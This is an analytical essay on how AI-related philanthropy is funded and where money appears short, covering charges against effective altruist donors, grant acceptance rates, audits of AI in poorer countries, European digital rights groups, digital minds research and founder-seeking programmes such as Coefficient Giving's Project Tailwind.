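The most prominent version of the charge in 2025 came from David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He claimed that wealthy effective altruists had manufactured public distrust of AI through a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune (2025). Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted, and who traces much of their money to a small circle of donors.

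Weiss-Blatt's point about concentration fits the grant records. Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from it, because people have their own reasons to distrust AI, including concerns about jobs and privacy. Participants in Omidyar's 2023 focus groups ranked immediate harms above existential risk. If donors focused on catastrophic risk had created the public's worries, extinction would probably have ranked higher.

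Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that some safety groups accused both Sacks and OpenAI of using the attacks to intimidate and silence them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer had also questioned critics' motives. The groups' complaint may be justified, but who funds them is a separate question.

Other critics object to the donors' values. An essay that Pirate Wires (2026) republished from Compact attacks effective altruism for treating people's preference for their own families and neighbours as a defect. A related complaint is that such giving neglects the American institutions that made the donors rich. According to The Next Web, Coefficient's chief executive, Berger, replied in September 2026 that Coefficient does fund work in the United States, but that the area is already comparatively well served. Berger also admitted that the name "effective altruism"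 has "a lot of baggage".

That reply makes sense if you accept neglectedness as a test, which the critics don't. Coefficient's stronger answer to the charge of concentration is to bring in more donors. Its 2025 letter says it more than doubled the money it directed from sources other than Good Ventures that year. More donors would make grantees less dependent on one couple's fortune. But they would do less to widen the range of ideas if the same staff still chose the grants, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for the new AI wealth.

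### Following researchers or changing them

Suppose a researcher publishes three papers on AI deception after winning a safety grant. If she had already published two on the subject, the grant probably supported an existing interest and let her do more. If she had previously worked on image compression, the grant may have changed her subject. She may also have relabelled work she was doing anyway. Telling these cases apart requires her earlier record as well as a list of grants and papers.

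Some grants, such as BlueDot's for people changing careers, are meant to change what people do. Even these recipients chose to apply, so the money may only have enabled a move they already wanted. That still matters for the field, because someone who wants to study AI control but can't afford to quit their job won't produce any research on it.

To learn more about whether their money steers people's work, funders could compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them. The two groups should have similar interests and ability, so if they later worked on different topics, the money would probably be the reason. The open round run by grantmaking.ai had enough applicants for a small study, if the organisers shared their scores. Funders could also study FTX's grantees, who lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their work when FTX collapsed in November 2022. If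 many of them then went back to their old topics, the money had been keeping them in AI safety. If most stayed and found other donors, or worked for less, their own interests probably mattered more.

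## Which areas are left short of money?

The case for a shortage is strongest for independent evaluation of the AI systems that poorer countries already use, because hardly anyone pays for it. European groups that scrutinise AI also appear to have more good projects than they can fund. Small AI safety projects, by contrast, can apply to many more funders than they could in 2025, and the field's largest funder now worries more about finding founders than money.

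People use "under-resourced" to mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence:

- The subject gets little money. Grant totals can show this, if funders publish them.
- Good projects can't get money. To show this, someone has to judge the rejected projects and find out whether they got money elsewhere.
- The subject gets little money for the harm at stake. This takes an estimate of the harm and of how much of it more spending would prevent.

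Whether a field is short of money can be judged by its total funding, by whether the people working in it are funded, or by the size of the problem, and the answer can differ. If a donor pays the only three people who study a problem, the total is tiny but none of them lacks funding. AI safety receives more than a billion dollars a year, but someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone would still say that is too little.

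### What acceptance rates can show

Open calls are the most visible evidence of demand for funding. The European AI & Society Fund received a record number of proposals for its AI Accountability grants in 2025. Its report *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* describes similar demand in an earlier round. In AI safety, Manifund (2026) handled the payments for grantmaking.ai's round, which offered $5,000 to $50,000 to projects that reduce existential risk from AI, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the first round of the Alignment Project. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which funds projects on many subjects, published its figures in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

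| Open call | Applications | Funded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European fund, Ecosystem Grants | 159 | 7 | 4.4% |
| European fund, AI Accountability, 2025 | 325 | 15 | 4.6% |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% |

Funders with plenty of money turn away just as large a share of applicants, so these rates don't prove a severe shortage. The FTX Future Fund accepted about 4% of applications while it was giving away tens of millions of dollars. The much richer OpenAI Foundation funded at most 7% of the nonprofits that applied to its first community round.

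Acceptance rates also depend on how much effort it takes to apply. BlueDot's form for its smallest grants takes about 15 minutes. If a funder shortens its form and twice as many people apply, its acceptance rate will halve, even though it has just as much money and the extra applicants may be weak.

One project can also count as several rejections. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so a project that grantmaking.ai turned down in July could have won a grant in the autumn. And funders reject good projects for reasons other than a lack of money. The organisers of ACX Grants turned some down because they couldn't evaluate them in enough depth or had conflicts of interest.

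A better measure is the number of projects that a funder wanted to support but couldn't. According to Manifund, grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications and screened out 143. If all 33 winners were among those 91, the other 58 were endorsed but got no money. At the round's average grant of about $30,000, funding them all would have cost roughly $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

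The European fund has published a similar estimate, but only for its Ecosystem round. It had €200,000 for seven grants and said it could have funded at least three times as many applicants. That means at least 14 good projects missed out, and funding them would have cost about €400,000. If the same share of the 325 proposals in 2025 deserved money, about 28 good ones missed out that year. This is a guess, since the 2025 applicants may have been better or worse, but the fund did say it had "an abundance of strong work to choose from".

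The number of rejected applications can also understate a shortage. Funders that work by invitation reject few formal applications, however many people want their money, and a subject that nobody funds has no rejected applicants.

### Audits in poorer countries

Independent evaluation of working AI systems in poorer countries is largely underfunded. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments, and these were unevenly spread. They found no fully published independent audit of a working system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The three academic audits they found in South Asia were all in India and tested commercial face or speech recognition services rather than government systems.

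Governments in these countries spend heavily on AI and very little on overseeing it. Brazil's national plan provides about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which less than 0.5 per cent, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard contrast this with Britain, where a government study counted 524 firms that sell AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as they should. The comparison is inexact because it sets the number of firms in Britain against the number of published audits elsewhere, and British firms may do a lot of work that nobody publishes. But even if poorer countries had five times as many audits as have been published, most of their known public-sector algorithms would still never have been audited.

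There is also evidence of harm. In Buenos Aires, police were allowed to use facial recognition only to search for people on a list of fugitives. Experts who examined the system under a court order in 2022 found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list, and the system was declared unconstitutional. The examination happened because civil society groups had gone to court, and without a lawsuit probably no one would have done it.

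Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the underlying problem is a lack of money and that auditors will appear once somebody pays for audits. Funding would probably increase the number of auditors, but money alone doesn't give them access to a system or ensure that their findings are published. Amnesty International, which has far more resources than most groups, tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records. It couldn't get access, and published its method and its human rights findings instead. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, completed an audit of a Latin American country's national system for matching job seekers to vacancies, but the report was not released.

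The development banks and foundations that pay for these systems are better placed than outside donors to get them audited, because they can make access a condition of the money. An outside donor who gave auditors $10 million might get fewer finished audits than expected.

The new government institutes for AI safety are unlikely to fill the gap. Only two of the eleven members of their international network, Kenya and Singapore, are from the regions in the study. The institutes also concentrate on the most advanced models, so an older system that a hospital in Kenya uses to rank its patients would be outside their main work.

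### European digital rights groups

European groups that defend people's rights against AI are probably short of core funding. Two-year core grants from the European AI & Society Fund average about €63,000 a year per group, and a legal campaign can last much longer than the grant. The fund says many of its grantees' court victories in 2025 took years of continuous work, which is hard to sustain on a series of short projects.

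In Italy, the fund's money helped The Good Lobby Italia set up a coalition of digital rights groups that now shares research and policy priorities. A funder that supports only single projects might not have paid for this, because a coalition needs many meetings before it produces results.

Technical staff are a particular need. Civitates' *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap* describes a report that Civitates, a pooled fund for democracy in Europe, wrote with the European AI & Society Fund. Its examples show what technologists can add to a campaign group:

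- In 2021 Amnesty International found racial profiling in the algorithms that Dutch tax authorities used to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims.
- In 2024 Reversing.works found that the delivery company Glovo was tracking couriers outside their shifts and keeping hidden scores on them.
- In 2026 AI Forensics found that Grok, xAI's chatbot and image generator, was producing large numbers of sexualised images of women and children.

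Lawyers or campaigners alone would have struggled to prove any of these. Civitates also argues that European technology laws will achieve less than they could without groups that collect evidence for regulators. It wants the European Union to provide long-term, flexible money in its next multi-year budget, and suggests using fees and fines from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A staff member adds that hostility to these laws from the US administration and some technology companies may deter private funders.

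Civitates and the European AI & Society Fund both raise money for this work, so they have an interest in describing a gap. The 325 proposals are weaker evidence of a core funding shortage than they appear, because they were for projects on holding people to account for misusing AI. Nobody has published how many European groups asked for core funding and didn't get it. The evidence for a gap is mainly that the grants are small and few foundations make them.

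Work in smaller European countries and languages is plausibly underfunded, but there is little evidence to confirm it. National regulators enforce much of the AI Act, so each country needs people who can monitor them, read documents in the local language and understand the local courts. A Brussels office can't do all of that. The European AI & Society Fund supports groups in 27 countries, and if it had divided its €2.4 million for 2025 equally, each country would have received about €89,000. But the fund doesn't publish its spending by language, and national foundations may be funding work that international lists miss. A table of grants by country would help show where money is short.

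### Labour, children and data centres

Work on AI and jobs has probably gained more money since 2025 than work on any other near-term harm, because of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million programme. Humanity AI's labour theme and Coefficient's call on health and wellbeing add to this. However, Arizona State University lists other subjects that will compete for Coefficient's money, such as clinical trials and the priorities of global health funders.

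Most of this money is for studying or softening the effects of AI on employment. The Glovo investigation instead examined how an employer used software to watch and rank its existing workers, which a forecast of job losses would not have revealed. The European AI & Society Fund pays for some work of this kind, and Humanity AI's open call accepts projects in which workers resist surveillance, but the amounts are much smaller. Labour as a whole is therefore no longer an obvious gap, though investigations of particular employers may still be underfunded.

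AI's harm to children is easier to document than a shortage of money to address it. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers young people, but it had not published its grants by 1 November 2026. Humanity AI's education theme covers schools, which is a separate issue from sexualised images or teenagers' dependence on chatbots. Child protection charities may well be spending some of their ordinary budgets on AI, but no one has totalled that spending.

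The field seems to lack a large funder without the OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest. Outside the foundation, a group investigating chatbots and self-harm wouldn't find a fund of similar size devoted to the subject.

The known grants for work on data centres' environmental harm are small. Foxglove's €160,000 also has to cover its work on newsrooms and Amazon workers, and AI Now covers climate as one of several subjects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's climate round was larger but not limited to AI.

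AI funders clearly give the subject little, but their grants don't prove that it is neglected. A climate foundation could fund a campaign over a data centre's electricity or water use without calling it an AI grant. How much other funders give is unknown. To measure the gap, somebody would need to search climate funders' records for grants concerning data centres, and nobody seems to have done this.

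### Small AI safety projects

A year ago, someone seeking $30,000 for AI safety research would have struggled to get it. The Long-Term Future Fund, the usual place to apply, made only 20 grants in 2025. Manifund says the number of funding options has grown quickly since then.

| Source | Typical size | Stated speed |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | about 4 weeks |
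| Falcon Fund, on Manifund's platform | $25,000 to $150,000 | about a week |
| Jan Beckers' fund | not published | first reply within 21 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks |

Lightcone Commons also takes applications all year. Halcyon Futures, which starts new organisations, offers grants of up to $500,000 for people changing careers and up to $3 million for new nonprofits.

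Some of these funding sources are less dependable than others. The Falcon Fund had only $500,000 for its call. The Transformative AI Fund warned of delays, and nearly three months after its launch none of its grants were public. Grantmaking.ai hasn't announced a second round, and the Future of Life Institute has paused its fellowship for PhD students while it reassesses the programme. Small funds on particular subjects can also be quickly oversubscribed. One for research on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or switch it off, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

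Even so, this is one of the weaker cases for a shortage. The best evidence for it is the 58 unfunded projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers liked, which together would have cost less than two million dollars. Some have probably found the money by now. Legally awkward projects of the kind the Long-Term Future Fund had begun to avoid are a harder case, because extra money alone doesn't remove the legal risk.

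### Good Ventures and digital minds

The best-documented case of a funding gap opening and partly closing began in 2024, when Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, withdrew from several "sub-causes", its term for parts of larger programmes. These made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme. If it was still giving about $700 million a year, as Open Philanthropy had planned for 2023, the cuts came to less than $35 million. Good Ventures also stopped expanding into new causes by default.

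Good Ventures said it had grown so fast that its leaders were "stretched too thin". Every new subject took their time and energy, and they wanted to fund fewer things, chosen because they believed in them more strongly. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision and that the cuts were not a judgement on the grantees' work. It admitted it was very likely giving up significant opportunities, and hoped other donors would take on some of them.

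The announcement didn't name the causes. Grantees and others soon identified some of them, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Open Philanthropy confirmed another, research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Its staff had wanted to explore this research, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it. Much of what researchers in this area lost was money they had only hoped to receive.

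Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in a long public exchange with critics. Besides using his money, unusual grants took up his attention, caused him stress and used up his political influence, because he had to defend them. He worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. But he thought the research was worth doing, and since it needed little money, he hoped somebody else would fund and defend it.

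Habryka, who runs Lightcone and said it had lost funding too, thought this was a serious mistake. He argued that a field that drops its strangest questions also loses the people those questions attract, including other donors such as Tallinn and Buterin. There is no good way to test this, but other donors did step in to fund work on digital minds, including Jed McCaleb, whom Habryka had also named as a donor drawn in by such work.

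In 2025, McCaleb's foundation, The Navigation Fund, joined Longview and Macroscopic to offer grants and fellowships for work on digital sentience. Freitas-Groff (2025) announced the partnership in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* invited applications for both research and public education. Applications closed that July, about a year after the withdrawal.

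The new donors left some projects unfunded. After the round, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* advertised about $2.5 million of vetted projects that could start as soon as they were funded. This is much better evidence of a shortage than an acceptance rate, although Longview was using the figure to attract donors. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, the Navigation Fund later passed its share of the work to the Astera Institute, which McCaleb also founded.

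In October 2025 Good Ventures said it was again open to grants on digital minds. It also became willing to consider more right-of-centre work on AI policy. In 2026 Longview Philanthropy ran another call for proposals, with typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and fellowships worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) calls the small number of people working on digital minds the main bottleneck. It also says that research on which features are associated with sentience, and whether AI systems have them, should be at least ten times larger.

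If Longview is right, the subject is still under-resourced for its importance, but another $10 million would mostly have to be spent on training researchers before it could pay for much research. Longview's call reflects this by funding students, career changers and mentoring schemes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also hired people to work on these questions, which helps the subject grow but takes some of its very few specialists away from independent work.

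The animal causes recovered less fully. The Navigation Fund agreed to support insect welfare work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, through 2026. Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure replacement funding at the time. A cut that was tiny for Good Ventures could remove most of the money from a subject with only one or two donors, and the replacement money could also come from a single donor.

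### Catastrophic risks other than AI

Several organisations that study other threats to civilisation have shrunk while AI safety has grown. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans for food shortages after events such as a nuclear war, has had to make large cuts. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute have also shrunk. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute has closed, though apparently for reasons other than money.

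A rough breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants found that its spending on other long-term risks stayed about level over five years while its spending on AI rose, so AI may not have taken money from work on those risks. Some groups doing that work could still have lost funding if the money went to different organisations.

Biosecurity probably explains a lot of this. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to it in all of 2024 and more than five times that in roughly the first eight months of 2026. BlueDot also funds biosecurity, and all ten projects on its public wish list in November 2026 were about it. Funding for pandemic preparedness is no longer lagging, though it may still be too low for the harm a pandemic could do.

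The case for a shortage is stronger for work on nuclear war and food supply. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced a fund with a broader remit, won't pay for nuclear or biosecurity work unless it also involves AI. EA Funds says it sees fewer opportunities in these areas and has little expertise in them. Longview still has a fund for nuclear weapons policy and helped start a $10 million group of nuclear funders. That $10 million is 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

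Older foundations concerned with peace and security also fund nuclear work, so $10 million isn't the field's whole budget. It is much harder to think of another natural funder for research on feeding people after a disaster, so this is one of the more convincing funding gaps outside AI, although the evidence is a handful of struggling organisations, not a count of good projects turned away.

### Projects that lack founders

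Funders also publish lists of work that they would like to support and can't find. In late 2025 Coefficient's AI governance team wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most of the activities that would help the world handle transformative AI had no significant project behind them. Its examples include:

- advice on AI policy in important countries that funders have neglected
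- better written specifications of how AI models should behave
- software to stop thieves from copying a model out of a company's computers
- tools to detect dangerous behaviour by AI systems in everyday use
- a better system for reporting and tracking AI incidents
- ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an AI treaty

Some of this work already existed, but on a smaller scale than the team wanted. The team said the gaps remained mainly because it and other funders didn't get promising applications, so it planned to hire recruiters to search for founders.

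Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a larger attempt to solve the same problem. It says AI has "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and compares AI with industries that have built their own safety institutions, such as accident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance. Coefficient calls talent the bottleneck, so it is recruiting scouts, planning workshops and pitch days, and paying people who refer successful founders.

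According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a founder can start with $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months. The next stage is $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months, and larger grants can follow. Founders can ask for more money after as little as three months and pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. They may propose something that isn't on Coefficient's list, or a new team inside an existing organisation.

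Most of these projects aren't short of money in the first two senses of "under-resourced". Coefficient has set money aside and is waiting for applicants. It has also said it will keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", so some applicants in AI safety will still go unfunded. But another $50 million for Tailwind might change very little, whereas a much smaller sum could have paid for every good proposal that the European AI & Society Fund had to refuse.

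The two kinds of shortage overlap in places. A public system for reporting AI incidents could record both a chatbot that harmed a child and an agent that escaped its controls. An independent auditor of welfare algorithms would need some of the same skills as an auditor of advanced models. But Tailwind is limited to catastrophic risk, so the welfare auditor would not qualify.

Some funding gaps that have narrowed could widen again. Coefficient has become a little less dependent on Good Ventures, and in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from other donors across all its causes. But many donors' fortunes still depend on AI shares. In October 2026 Chen asked people who work on AI safety funding how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed Claude's estimate of 10% and said they would have guessed higher.

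A founder who gets an 18- to 36-month Tailwind grant at the start of 2027 will need to renew it between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. If AI companies have crashed by then, the money may be gone. Someone who answered Chen suggested that this might matter less because funding would be worth much less in that world. That may be true of research on systems that nobody can afford to build any more, but the hospitals, tax offices and employers that already use AI would probably go on using it, and someone would still have to pay to check it.
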